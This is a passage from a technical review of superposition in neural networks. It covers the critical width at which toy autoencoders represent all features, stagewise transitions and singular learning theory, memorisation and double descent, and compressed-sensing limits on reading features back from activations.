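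The number of features per dimension, r/m, peaks near the transition. Above m*, all n features are already represented, so r stays at n and extra width only spreads their directions further apart.

### Deriving the critical width

The critical width comes from comparing the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from storing it. Guo and colleagues assume, based on their trained networks, that r features have directions of equal length and the other n − r have no direction. They then choose the r that gives the lowest loss.

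If the network drops a feature and the bias supplies its average value, the expected error is the feature's variance, 4p/3 − p², which is about 4p/3 when p is small. This error does not depend on m.

**The interference on a stored feature.** Reading along wᵢ picks up the overlap of wᵢ with every other active feature. If r directions spread as evenly as possible through m dimensions, their mean squared overlap is (r − m)/(m(r − 1)), or roughly 1/m when r is much larger than m. On average Ēr/n stored features are active, and each has a mean squared strength of 4/3. Treating their contributions as independent gives interference with variance

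σ² ≈ (4/3) Ē(r/n)/m

**Filtering interference with a bias.** There are about n/Ē inactive features for every active one, 200 in the main experiment, and interference could produce a false output on each of them. A negative bias of size βσ removes all interference below that level. Guo and colleagues approximate interference by a normal distribution, so the share that gets through falls roughly as e^(−β²/2). To limit the combined error from the inactive features, that share must be about Ē/n, which gives β² ≈ 2 log(n/Ē), with natural logarithms throughout. The logarithm in m* comes from this relation. With 200 inactive features per active one, the bias has to be about 3.3 standard deviations.

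**The damage to active features.** The same bias also lowers the outputs of features that really are active. The network can compensate by making their directions slightly longer, but no single length corrects both weak and strong activations. For strengths between 0 and 2, the remaining squared error is about β²σ²/4. A feature is active with probability p, so storing it costs about

(2p/3) × (r/n) × Ē log(n/Ē) / m

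**The balance.** Write f for the fraction r/n and M for Ē log(n/Ē). Adding up the stored and dropped features gives an average loss per feature of

(2p/3) × [ f²M/m + 2(1 − f) ]

The f² appears because storing more features increases both the number of outputs that suffer interference and the amount each one suffers. The loss is lowest at f = m/M, as long as that is at most 1. The represented fraction therefore grows in proportion to width and reaches 1 at

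m* ≈ Ē log(n/Ē)

With n = 10,000, the critical width is about 265 for Ē = 50 and about 460 for Ē = 100. It less than doubles when the number of active features doubles, because the logarithm falls from 5.3 to 4.6.

Storing the last feature lowers a network's total loss only once the width exceeds M. That is twice the width at which, with every other feature stored, a feature's own loss is the same whether it is stored or dropped (M/2, or about 132 for Ē = 50). The threshold is higher because each stored feature also adds interference to all the others. At width M/2, a network has a lower total loss if it stores only half the features.

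### How far to trust the number

The scaling is better supported than its constant factor. When Guo and colleagues divided the width by Ē log(n/Ē), the transitions for different values of Ē lined up. At Ē = 50, the narrowest network they treat as fully representing has a width of 350, so the simple formula gives the right order of magnitude but may give too small a width.

The derivation also assumes that the bias is small compared with the strength of an active feature, but this assumption fails near m*. At m = M, the formulas give a bias of √(8/3), or about 1.6, while the average strength is only 1. At a width of c × M, the bias is √(8/(3c)) for any n and Ē. The balance between storing and dropping features therefore depends on c, which supports the scaling, but a calculation that assumes a small bias cannot determine the exact c at which the transition occurs.

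Experiments expose the same weakness. For other distributions of strength, with mean v̄ and variance σᵥ², the formula becomes

m* ≈ [4σᵥ² / (v̄² + σᵥ²)] × Ē log(n/Ē)

The bracket equals 1 for strengths between 0 and 2. According to the formula, m* should be zero when all strengths are the same and grow as they become more variable, but in the trained networks it fell as they became more variable. The formula also gives a constant r/m below the transition, about 38 for the main experiment, but the measured ratio changes with width. When Guo and colleagues minimise their approximate loss numerically, without the final simplifications, the results reproduce the trend with variability and follow the measured r/n closely.

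The critical width resembles the compressed-sensing bound. It is also close to a limit that Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove for a single ReLU step, which can identify up to roughly m/log n active features in a random input. The second similarity makes sense because a trained toy autoencoder has only one ReLU step for reading its features.

### What happens to the loss

Far below m*, most of the loss comes from dropped features. It is about (4/3)Ē/n per feature and depends only weakly on width. Far above m*, it comes from interference and is about

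(2/3) Ē² log(n/Ē) / (mn)

Doubling the width then halves the loss. Doubling Ē from 50 to 100 multiplies the loss by about 3.5, compared with 2 in a very narrow network.

The change at m* is gentler than the kink at a crossing in a tiny network. In the simple formula, the loss and its slope are continuous at m*, and only the curvature jumps. In the trained networks, the loss bends near the transition.

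That bend alone does not identify the transition. Guo and colleagues also trained networks in which they forced all directions to have the same length, so partial representation was impossible. The loss of these networks followed a similar curve with a similar bend. Loss alone therefore cannot show whether a network has dropped some features completely or represented all of them poorly.

The predicted loss above m* is slightly too high because the interference in trained networks is not quite normally distributed. Only positive interference can pass the ReLU, and training arranges the directions so that large positive values are rarer than in a normal distribution. The discrepancy shrinks as m/n approaches zero.

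### When all features can be treated alike

Before this transition was known, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, calculated the loss of a large toy autoencoder by assuming that it treats all features alike. Every feature then has the same signal strength, bias and amount of interference, which leaves only three numbers to optimise, however many weights the network has.

The evidence came from networks with 128 to 8,192 features. In one with 512 features and p = 0.045, the multiplier from each feature to its own output was 1.29, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the biases were all close to −0.18. The smallest networks were less uniform, especially when features were rare and the layer was narrow compared with n, but the differences shrank as n grew.

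Cowsik and colleagues also built a set of weights by hand from a Hadamard matrix, a regular pattern of +1s and −1s. They adjusted only the overall scale and a shared bias, and the loss was essentially the same as that of trained networks, whose weights lack this pattern. So at this scale the exact arrangement of directions hardly matters, as long as interference is as small and as evenly spread as possible.

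The assumption fits when all features are represented and equally frequent. It fails below m*, where only some features have a direction. Yet the loss that Cowsik and colleagues calculate still agrees with the results of Guo and colleagues on both sides of m*. For strengths between 0 and 1, the loss in very narrow networks is about p/3, which is the loss from dropping a feature. Interference swamps the signal in these networks, so representing every feature badly gives nearly as much loss as dropping them all. When m is well above Ē, the loss falls to about pĒ/m, up to logarithmic factors.

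The two papers disagree about the weights. Cowsik and colleagues report that features became more alike as n grew, across all the widths and sparsities they tested, whereas Guo and colleagues found two distinct groups at n = 10,000. This may be because Cowsik and colleagues used separate matrices for storing and reading features, instead of W and its transpose. They also stopped training once the average loss over 100 steps no longer improved on the previous 100, which could end a run on a plateau before the features had separated. The experiment by Guo and colleagues is more direct evidence for the tied network used in most toy-model work.

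### Features that fire unequally or together

Real features are unlikely to be equally common, so Guo and colleagues let the firing probability of the i-th most common feature fall as i^(−ε) while keeping Ē fixed. At ε = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the most common feature fires about five times as often as the average one, and the rarest about 0.8 times as often.

Narrow networks then tend to keep the common features and drop the rare ones. Dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss, while storing it exposes another output to interference on nearly every input. Full representation therefore requires more width as ε increases, but the loss falls because common features get a larger share of the space and receive less interference. They need less filtering, so their biases are less negative and their directions are slightly shorter. A longer direction therefore does not indicate a more common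 feature in this setting.

The transition is clear only for ε up to about 1. At ε = 2, the lengths vary continuously even in narrow networks, and no gap separates represented features from dropped ones. Guo and colleagues could test such steep distributions only with Ē = 1, because with more active features, the most common one would have needed a firing probability above 1. Their theory assumes that Ē is large, so they observed the limit on ε but did not predict it. The limit matters for language because Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found an exponent close to 1 for the frequencies of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

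The training procedure can move the boundary too. In a similar toy model, Liu and colleagues changed the fraction of represented features at a fixed width by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights. Guo and colleagues trained without weight decay, and their m* therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the data.

Correlation between features also affects the critical width. When Guo and colleagues made the number of active features vary more from one input to the next, with the average fixed at 20, the critical width rose. It cannot keep rising indefinitely, because if all features always fired together at the same strength, a single dimension would be enough to reconstruct every input. In their setup, every pair of features was equally likely to fire together, so the result does not cover features that come in families, such as a broad topic and its subtopics.

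Guo and colleagues name several other limits. They assume that features are directions, and they train on unlimited fresh inputs instead of a finite dataset. They expect the transition to occur with other architectures and loss functions, but they have not checked.

### More width, or more features?

If the data stay fixed, widening a network moves it towards full representation. Larger language models are wider, but they may not leave out fewer features, because the number of features a layer has to represent, and the number active at once, could also grow with the model. The experimenter supplies the features in the toy autoencoder, whereas earlier layers compute them in a language model, and a larger model may compute more.

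The two numbers have very different effects on the critical width:

| Features n | Active at once Ē | Ē log(n/Ē) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 265 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 380 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 495 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 460 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 2,650 |

Increasing n a hundredfold at fixed Ē less than doubles the critical width. If n and Ē both grow tenfold, the critical width also grows tenfold, so a network ten times wider is no closer to full representation. If Ē grows faster than width, a larger network can move back towards partial representation.

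There is some evidence that n grows with model size. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, reports that larger language models need SAEs with more learned directions to reach the same reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity. But learned directions are only a rough proxy for features, and because sparsity is held fixed, the result doesn't show how Ē changes, which matters far more. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, used SAE counts in the same formula and estimated a critical width of about 1,065 for Pythia-410M, a small language model whose actual width is 1,024. These widths are so close that, given the uncertain constant in the formula, the model could be on either side of the transition.

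## Sudden changes during training and as data grows

Transitions also occur within a single training run, and as the training set grows.

### Steps in the loss

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy autoencoder with many equally important features and tracked each feature's dimensionality. All the features ended up in opposed pairs, which give each feature a dimensionality of 1/2. Some features jumped from one value to another and swapped places rather than drifting smoothly towards 1/2. The loss dropped at each jump, slightly at the first and more at the second.

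They could watch the feature directions directly in a smaller network, which had six features in three dimensions. The features came in two groups of three, and the members of a group always fired together. The loss fell in distinct stages, and the arrangement of the feature directions changed in each one. The network first learned roughly what a linear network would, keeping only the directions in which the data varied most. Later the feature directions moved apart and ended as the corners of an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other group. This layout makes sense because features from different groups rarely fire together. Other runs took different routes, apparently depending on which arrangement was nearest when an earlier stage ended.

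Elhage and colleagues reported these observations but left the explanation to later work. Chen and colleagues explained much of the two-dimensional case. In their version of the model, only one feature is active at a time, so they could write down the expected loss exactly and look for its critical points, near which gradient descent slows down. At many of these, some of the features point to the corners of a regular polygon and the network drops the rest.

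Each polygon has several variants that differ in their biases. With six features, a dropped feature can have a negative bias, which makes its output always zero, or a bias of 1/12, the feature's average value. A feature at a corner can also have a bias so negative that its output is always zero, so the network has in effect dropped it too. Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of critical points for six features.

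In a typical run where the loss fell in steps, the network moved from a square with one silent corner (three features) to a full square (four) and then to a pentagon (five). The loss levelled off at each shape and fell quickly between them, for example from 0.104 at the square to 0.069 at the pentagon. Only about a quarter of 30 random seeds produced such a run, even though Chen and colleagues started training close to a square to make transitions easier to see. In another 400 runs with more varied starting weights, the loss again stayed mostly at values that match known polygons.

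*Spectral Superposition* (2026) later suggested why some shapes persist once training reaches them. In its theory, when features use up all the available capacity, each one settles into one of several orthogonal subspaces, and capacity no longer shifts between features in different subspaces. The resulting arrangements are stable under gradient descent.

### Why more data can change the preferred solution

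As the number of examples grows, the Bayesian posterior can also switch from one polygon to another. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, predicts when this switch occurs. The theory applies to models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can give the same output.

Let T be the number of training examples. The posterior probability near a critical point depends on two things:

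- **Fit.** If the loss there is L, the probability contains a factor of about e^(−TL).
- **Volume.** T examples can barely distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/T. What counts is therefore how much of the weight space lies within 1/T of the lowest loss nearby. That volume shrinks roughly as T^(−λ), where λ is the local learning coefficient. A solution with a large λ is complex in the sense that the weights need to be set precisely.

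Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

F ≈ T·L + λ log T + c

The constant c mostly reflects the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. Here the prior favours small weights. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

For the pentagon and hexagon, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss. A model with six features in two dimensions has 18 parameters, made up of 12 weights and 6 biases. At the hexagon, rotating the whole figure is the only change that doesn't affect the loss, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, the dropped feature's two weights and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, so λ = 14/2 = 7. Counting directions doesn't give the right λ at more degenerate critical points, including some of the squares.

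The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.04819 compared with 0.06874, but it is more complex and has larger weights. With the constants that Chen and colleagues use, 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, the comparison comes out as follows:

| Examples T | F for the pentagon | F for the hexagon | Odds, pentagon to hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 34 to 1 |
| 500 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 6 to 1 |
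| 600 | 89.6 | 89.7 | about even |
| 700 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 1 to 6 |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | 1 to 1,700 |

The exact crossing is at 601 examples. To test this, Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior for ten datasets of each size and counted the corners of each arrangement. They observed the switch between 600 and 700 examples, which fits the prediction well. The odds change steeply but don't truly jump, as expected at finite T.

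However, much of the predicted number comes from the prior. Without the constants, the two free energies would cross at about 445 examples. The formula is also an approximation for large T, and Chen and colleagues could no longer classify the samples reliably below 400 examples.

### Gradient descent takes its own path

Chen and colleagues trained their networks on 1,000 examples. With that much data, the formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon in the posterior, but gradient descent never took a network from the pentagon to the hexagon.

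They nevertheless propose a link in one direction. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that whenever training moves from one arrangement to another, the posterior also switches between the same two arrangements at some sample size. Since training lowers the loss, whether this holds depends mostly on whether the complexity λ rises. If λ fell too, the new arrangement would usually be preferable at every sample size, and the free energies would never cross.

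In the training runs, the estimated λ did rise each time the loss dropped, which is encouraging but thin evidence. For two of the observed transitions, the predicted switch comes at such a small sample size that the analysis was inconclusive. The method for estimating λ also gave negative values at the most degenerate squares. The true λ cannot be negative, so only the ranking of the estimates is usable at those points.

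### From storing examples to storing features

With very little data, a toy autoencoder may not store the true features at all. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained networks of width 2 on data with n = 10,000 features, each active with probability p = 0.001, so about ten were active in each example. They scaled every example to length 1 and varied only the size of the training set.

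For small training sets, the feature directions in W look like a meaningless scatter, but the activation vectors of the training examples form a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network has memorised the examples by treating each one as a feature. This works because two examples with ten active features out of 10,000 seldom have any in common, and because the network only sees one example at a time. With T training examples, it in effect has T features with exactly one active at a time, which is the easiest case for superposition. Applying the formula for feature dimensionality to examples instead of features gives each example a dimensionality of 2/T.

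When the training set is large, the network instead arranges five of the true features in a pentagon and largely ignores the other 9,995. Most examples contain at most one of those five features, so their activation vectors also trace out a pentagon.

In between, neither the features nor the examples form a clean shape, and the loss on new data rises before it falls again. This is double descent, a pattern in which more data or a larger model makes performance worse for a while. *Double Descent Demystified* (2023) shows that in ordinary linear regression, the pattern disappears if any one of three conditions is missing. One condition is that even the best possible model leaves some error. The toy autoencoder meets that condition without any noise in its data, because two dimensions cannot hold 10,000 features. Henighan and colleagues also found double descent in wider networks and when they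 varied width instead of the amount of data.

The change itself is better established than the dataset size at which it occurs. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes, but his middle regime ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples rather than the original's 700 to 5,000 or so. His test losses in that regime reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor the original team could explain the discrepancy. The middle regime is wide in both experiments, so the change is gradual, with no sharp threshold.

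Jermyn also found that the dataset size at which features appeared depended on the firing probability. Networks began to store features once the training set contained each of them about ten times, or about 10,000 examples at p = 0.001, though this rule held less cleanly in wider networks. Weight decay limits how large the weights can grow, and so might limit how many examples the network can memorise, but changing it did not affect when features appeared.

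If something similar holds for language models, it would apply to each feature separately, so a model could learn its common features while still memorising examples of the rare ones. The two kinds of storage can coexist. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, the network stored that example at one of the pentagon's five corners and features at the other four.

### How many examples it takes to find a feature

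Jermyn's rule of ten is an observation about one toy model. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) derive a sharp threshold for a different kind of network. Their networks have two layers and learn to predict a number y from a d-dimensional input x. The value of y depends on x only through a few hidden directions, and Montanari and Wang call learning those directions feature learning. These networks are wide enough to store the features, so the threshold concerns whether a network finds them.

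A hidden direction is easy to find if y tends to be larger when x points along it, because the first few steps of gradient descent will detect it. If y is instead the square of x's component along the hidden direction, then x and −x always give the same y, and their contributions cancel in any average of the inputs. Montanari and Wang prove that no fixed number of gradient steps finds such a hard direction when d is large.

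Learning then depends on the curvature of the loss at the point where easy progress stops. Above a critical ratio of examples to input dimensions, the loss curves downward along a direction that partly matches the hidden one, and gradient descent can escape along it. Below that ratio, no downward direction carries any information about the hidden direction.

For the squared example, the critical ratio is about 6.0 for a network with a single neuron, while the best known algorithm needs only 0.5. In simulations, a specially chosen starting point reduced the network's critical ratio about fivefold, so the threshold depends on the training procedure as much as on the data. The activation function, loss function and learning rate also affect it.

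The same picture explains grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later, often suddenly. In a run with d = 5,000 and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the loss on new data stayed high. Then the neuron lined up with the hidden direction, and the gap between the two losses closed. The delay grows as the number of examples per dimension falls towards the threshold, because the downward curvature weakens.

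The result rests on strong assumptions:

- The inputs are normally distributed with no structure of their own.
- The number of examples and the input dimension both tend to infinity in a fixed ratio, while the number of hidden directions stays fixed.
- Gradient descent uses all the examples at every step and trains only the first layer.
- The theory covers a single neuron or a very wide layer.

Within this setting, Montanari and Wang prove that the curvature changes. Their argument that this change decides whether later training succeeds is heuristic, although simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions support it. Earlier work had established only the rough scaling. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) shows that a two-layer network needs a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, which is too imprecise to locate a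 threshold.

### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, networks that use attention to pass information between positions in a text. Their loss curves usually look smooth, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that they may consist of many small jumps.

The shape of the loss curve can't settle this. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a toy network on 1,024 features of unequal frequency. When every feature had its own dimension, the network learned common features long before rare ones, but the total loss still fell smoothly. When the features had to share dimensions, the network learned them in parallel and the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. But the feature directions in this second network were random and fixed, so they could not rearrange as they do in toy autoencoders.

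The best-known sudden change in transformers is the formation of induction heads, the parts of the attention mechanism that continue repeated patterns. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, they raise the probability of "Potter" after the next "Harry". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that induction heads form within a short window early in training, often leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. In the same window, models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. These measurements of what attention heads do and how well the model predicts don't establish whether any feature gained or lost a direction.

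Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the local learning coefficient to small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Changes in the estimated coefficient divided training into stages. In a two-layer language model, these stages matched changes in behaviour, as the model went from predicting common word pairs to predicting longer phrases and then to using induction heads. Unlike in the toy autoencoder, the coefficient sometimes fell from one stage to the next. It measures the shape of the loss around the current weights, so it can indicate that something in the network has changed, but not which features are involved.

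*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring storage. It used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of features for several checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Each feature has a separate vector at every checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present. Most features began to form around the same point in training, after a period in which the model mainly learned simple word statistics. More complex features tended to form later. This evidence about the model's internal representations is limited to what the crosscoder captures, so a feature it misses would look as if the model had never stored it.

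### Can hidden states alone reveal the onset?

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, tries to detect the start of structure without labels and without first extracting features. The method fits a set of clusters to a network's activation vectors during training. All the clusters have the same precision β, the inverse of their variance, and their centres begin at the same point, the mean of the data. Whether they stay there depends on a critical precision:

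β_c = 1 / (the largest variance of the activations along any direction)

The shared centre is stable below β_c, but once β exceeds β_c, any small disturbance pushes the centres apart along the direction in which the activations vary most. Yang takes this crossing as the point where the network's representation can first support separate concepts.

The main test used small transformers that learn addition modulo 97, a standard example of grokking. The crossing came at about step 37, but accuracy on new sums didn't jump until around step 8,900. Yang explains the gap as a slow escape from an unstable state. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed the jump to about step 147,000.

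The signal has limited use as an early warning, though, because it does not distinguish networks that will generalise from those that won't. All 15 runs in the main comparison crossed the threshold within the first 60 steps. The three runs without weight decay also crossed it, at about step 36, but none had generalised after 50,000 steps. The crossing may still be necessary for generalisation. It depends only on the overall spread of the activations, so it also cannot show that a network has stored any particular feature.

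Yang also used the method to follow an SAE as it learned from the activations of one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model that was already trained and kept fixed. Yang did this instead of fitting clusters directly to the activations because the activations vary about 380 times as much in one direction as they do on average, so such clusters are past the threshold from the start.

The quality of the SAE's directions was partly predictable after 5% of its training. Yang took the 100 tokens that most strongly activated each direction and scored the direction by the share of them that belonged to their most common part of speech. The tenth of directions with the highest scores at step 1,000 averaged 0.82 at step 20,000, compared with 0.47 for the lowest tenth and 0.22 for randomly chosen tokens. The language model did not change during this experiment, so the transition took place entirely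 in the SAE used to read its features.

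## When stored features can be read back

An SAE like the one in Yang's last experiment has to find the feature directions and estimate each feature's value on a given input. Compressed sensing and related theory deal with the second task, assuming the decoder already has the directions. Whether the values can be recovered then depends on the width m, the number k of features active at once, and the decoder.

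*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which people often treat as the same. Features are linearly represented if the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and linearly accessible if a linear map can recover their values from that vector. A layer can represent features linearly without making them linearly accessible.

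### One linear map

A linear decoder gives each feature i a probe vector bᵢ and estimates the feature's value as

bᵢ·h = Σⱼ xⱼ (bᵢ·wⱼ)

The term with j = i is the signal, and the others are interference. For feature values between −1 and 1, Garg and colleagues require every estimate to be within ε of the true value on every input with at most k active features. At a fixed ε, they prove that a width of order k² log n is enough and that a width of order k² log(n/k)/log k is necessary.

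A short proof shows that a width of order k² log n is enough. It uses each feature's own unit direction as the probe for that feature, and requires all overlaps between directions to be smaller than ε/k. The total error then stays below ε even if all k active features push an estimate the same way. The largest overlap among n random directions is of order √(log n/m), where m is the width, so random directions meet the requirement when m is of order k² log n/ε².

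The lower bound is harder to prove because a probe doesn't have to point along its feature's direction, so a linear decoder can work well even when feature directions overlap. If the directions for "about cats" and "happy" overlap, a cat probe perpendicular to the happy direction and a happy probe perpendicular to the cat direction still read both features perfectly. Garg and colleagues even construct layouts in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and each probe is nearly perpendicular to its own feature.

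Their proof instead uses the n × n matrix of inner products bᵢ·wⱼ, which has rank at most m and diagonal entries close to 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, such a low-rank matrix must have large entries off the diagonal. Applying the theorem to every sufficiently large group of features shows that interfering pairs are common. By a counting argument, some probe then picks up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so when those k features are active together, the error exceeds ε.

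The lower bound applies only when k is small compared with n. For a million features and ε = 1/2, k can be at most about 36. A companion theorem for features that are either on or off allows k up to √n.

### Nearly all inputs instead of every input

The k² comes from requiring the readout to work for every combination of active features. Each of the k active features contributes interference of size about 1/√m. In the worst combination, all the contributions have the same sign and add up to about k/√m, so keeping the total small requires m of order k². In a typical combination, they partly cancel, leaving about √(k/m), so m only needs to be of order k, up to a logarithm.

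Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes the typical case precise. Fix any set of k active features, then draw all n directions at random. Without noise, a linear readout has all its errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2n/δ)

The active features can have any values between −1 and 1, as long as the values do not depend on the directions. The bound implies that a typical draw of directions works for most active sets, but it doesn't guarantee that one draw works for every active set. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, the bound was conservative, and a normal approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

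### Adding a bias and a ReLU

Garg and colleagues show that, for on/off features, the near-k² lower bound still holds after adding a bias and a ReLU. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings. If its output is positive exactly when a feature is on, then the linear reading was already higher for every input with the feature on than for any input with it off, so a threshold on the linear reading would also have worked.

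The ReLU can still greatly reduce the average error. Shi and colleagues calculate the effect for two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, stored in opposite directions in one dimension. The best linear estimate explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 99% at p = 0.01. A low linear-probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

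Ivanitskiy and colleagues study when the toy autoencoder's readout correctly identifies which 0/1 features are active. For unit directions, the bias they use subtracts the average interference and puts the cut-off halfway between the "off" and "on" readings, so the readout succeeds if the remaining interference on every feature is below 1/2. If features fire independently and their directions are evenly spread, this interference has variance of about k/m. The readout then succeeds on nearly all inputs with k up to order m/log n, provided the largest overlap between directions is also well below 1/log n.

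There is an exact worst-case test for a known W. For each feature, the test adds the k largest positive overlaps with other features to the absolute values of the k − 1 largest negative ones. If the feature directions have unit length, some choice of bias works for every input with at most k active features exactly when all these totals are below 1. Positive overlaps can raise the reading of an inactive feature and negative overlaps can lower the reading of an active one, so each total must stay below 1 to leave a gap between the two readings.

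For three directions at 120 degrees, every overlap is −1/2 and the test gives k = 2. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the ReLU identified two equally active features but gave them half their true strength. When n is much larger than m and all overlaps are equally large, each is about 1/√m, and the limit is about √m/2.

Neither the average-case nor the worst-case limit is obviously the right one for language. Real features don't fire independently, so a combination that is very rare in the theory could be common in text. Training could also arrange the directions to reduce interference between features that often occur together.

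### Sparse optimisation

A linear or ReLU decoder reads each feature separately and treats the others as noise. A stronger decoder looks for one set of feature values that explains the whole activation vector. Once it has accounted for one active feature, that feature no longer interferes with its estimates of the rest.

The standard method is basis pursuit, which chooses the list of values z with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those satisfying Wz = h. This favours lists with few nonzero entries. For suitable directions, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough for it to recover every input with at most k active features exactly. Random directions are suitable with high probability.

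The usual sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property, meaning that W nearly preserves the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. The bound is 2k because two inputs with k active features each can differ in up to 2k entries. If W mapped both inputs to the same activation vector, it would map their difference to zero, which the property rules out. The property also keeps the recovery error small when the activation vector contains a little noise.

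Three feature directions 120 degrees apart show why the condition matters. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength t, the activation vector is t(w₁ + w₂), which equals −t·w₃. Basis pursuit then returns feature 3 at −t, because the sum of absolute values is t instead of 2t. Forbidding negative values fixes this case, because every other allowed solution adds the same positive amount to all three features, which increases the sum. It does not fix the earlier collision, where three equally active features produce the same activation vector as no active features.

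Nobody can assume that a trained network's directions have the restricted isometry property, and checking it directly is impractical for a large W.

### How far apart the limits lie

A layer with m = 4,096 and n = 1,000,000 shows the size of the differences. The last column solves each formula for k, leaving out the constants:

| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Width needed | Active features k |
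|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination | Between k² log(n/k)/log k and k² log n | 17 to 38 |
| ReLU readout | Every combination of 0/1 features | k² | 64 |
| Linear map or ReLU readout | Nearly all | k log n | 296 |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination | k log(n/k) | 545 |

Including the factor of 1/2 for equal overlaps reduces the 64 to 32, which is within the linear range. This resolves the apparent contradiction with the result that a ReLU cannot do much better than a linear map in the worst case.

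The other constants also affect how many active features can be read back. An error below 1/2 is enough to tell 0 from 1. The construction by Garg and colleagues guarantees this accuracy for every combination of at most 4 active features, while Vompa's bound guarantees it for 26 with 99% probability. These are guarantees, so the true limits may be higher.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions two methods need to read back a given number of features. For a million features with 100 active at once, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for sparse optimisation and about 20,000 for a linear map. A typical transformer width of 4,096 is enough for sparse optimisation but far too small for a linear map.

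A language model's next layer starts with a linear map, so the model itself may need its features to be linearly accessible. But Vompa points out that transformers can in principle carry out an iterative form of sparse decoding. A model could then store features too densely for a single linear step to read. The theory does not show that trained models do this.

### Why sparse optimisation fails abruptly

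A width "of order k log(n/k)" leaves open what happens just below the limit. The mathematicians David Donoho and Jared Tanner answered this for random directions. The Donoho–Tanner transition occurs across a curve in the plane of the ratios m/n and k/m. As n grows with both ratios fixed, the probability that basis pursuit recovers a typical sparse input approaches 1 on one side of the curve and 0 on the other.

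When n is much larger than m, the curve lies close to m = 2k log(n/m). In the example above, this gives a limit of about 370 active features. The limit is lower if one set of directions has to work for every combination of active features.

The abruptness comes from geometry in high dimensions. Basis pursuit can fail only if some other list of values gives the same activation vector and has an equal or smaller sum of absolute values. W must send the difference between that list and the true one to zero. For random directions, the vectors that W sends to zero form a random subspace of n − m dimensions. The changes that do not increase the sum form a cone, which gets wider as k grows. The subspace and the cone always share the point at zero. Apart from that point, a random subspace in high dimensions almost always misses a cone below a certain size and almost always hits one above it.

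With n and k fixed, the success rate therefore stays near 0 as width increases, rises steeply around the critical width and levels off near 1. The rise is a gentle S-curve in small problems and steepens as n, m and k grow together, much as the curve for spins steepens when they are locked into a larger block.

Each point on such a plot is the share of random trials in which the decoder recovered the input exactly. A 50% success rate means that half the trials succeeded completely, not that each input was half recovered. The typical error of a linear readout shrinks gradually, as √(k/m), with no such jump.

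Barin-Pacela and colleagues looked for the transition in synthetic data by varying the ratio of width to number of features and measuring the correlation between recovered and true feature values. Across a range of n and k, recovery changed near m = 2k log(n/k), close to the classical result.

### The same formula as the critical width

The critical width in the toy autoencoder, m* ≈ Ē log(n/Ē), has the same form as the limit for sparse optimisation, with Ē, the average number of active features, in place of k. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network's own decoder links the two. In their view, training leaves some features unrepresented below the width at which a single thresholding step can no longer decode a fixed set of directions.

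This is plausible because both limits depend on how strong the signal is relative to interference. But the shared formula is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because it also follows from a more general limit on information. The number of ways to choose k active features out of n has a logarithm of roughly k log(n/k). If noise or rounding limits the information in each dimension, any decoder needs about that many dimensions to identify the active set.

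It is even weaker evidence that a network and its interpreter fail at the same width. The approximation by Guo and colleagues in fact suggests that they need not. With M = Ē log(n/Ē) as before, a network below the critical width stores fn features, where f = m/M, and about fĒ of them are active at once. Putting these numbers into the compressed-sensing formula gives

fĒ log(fn/(fĒ)) = fM = m

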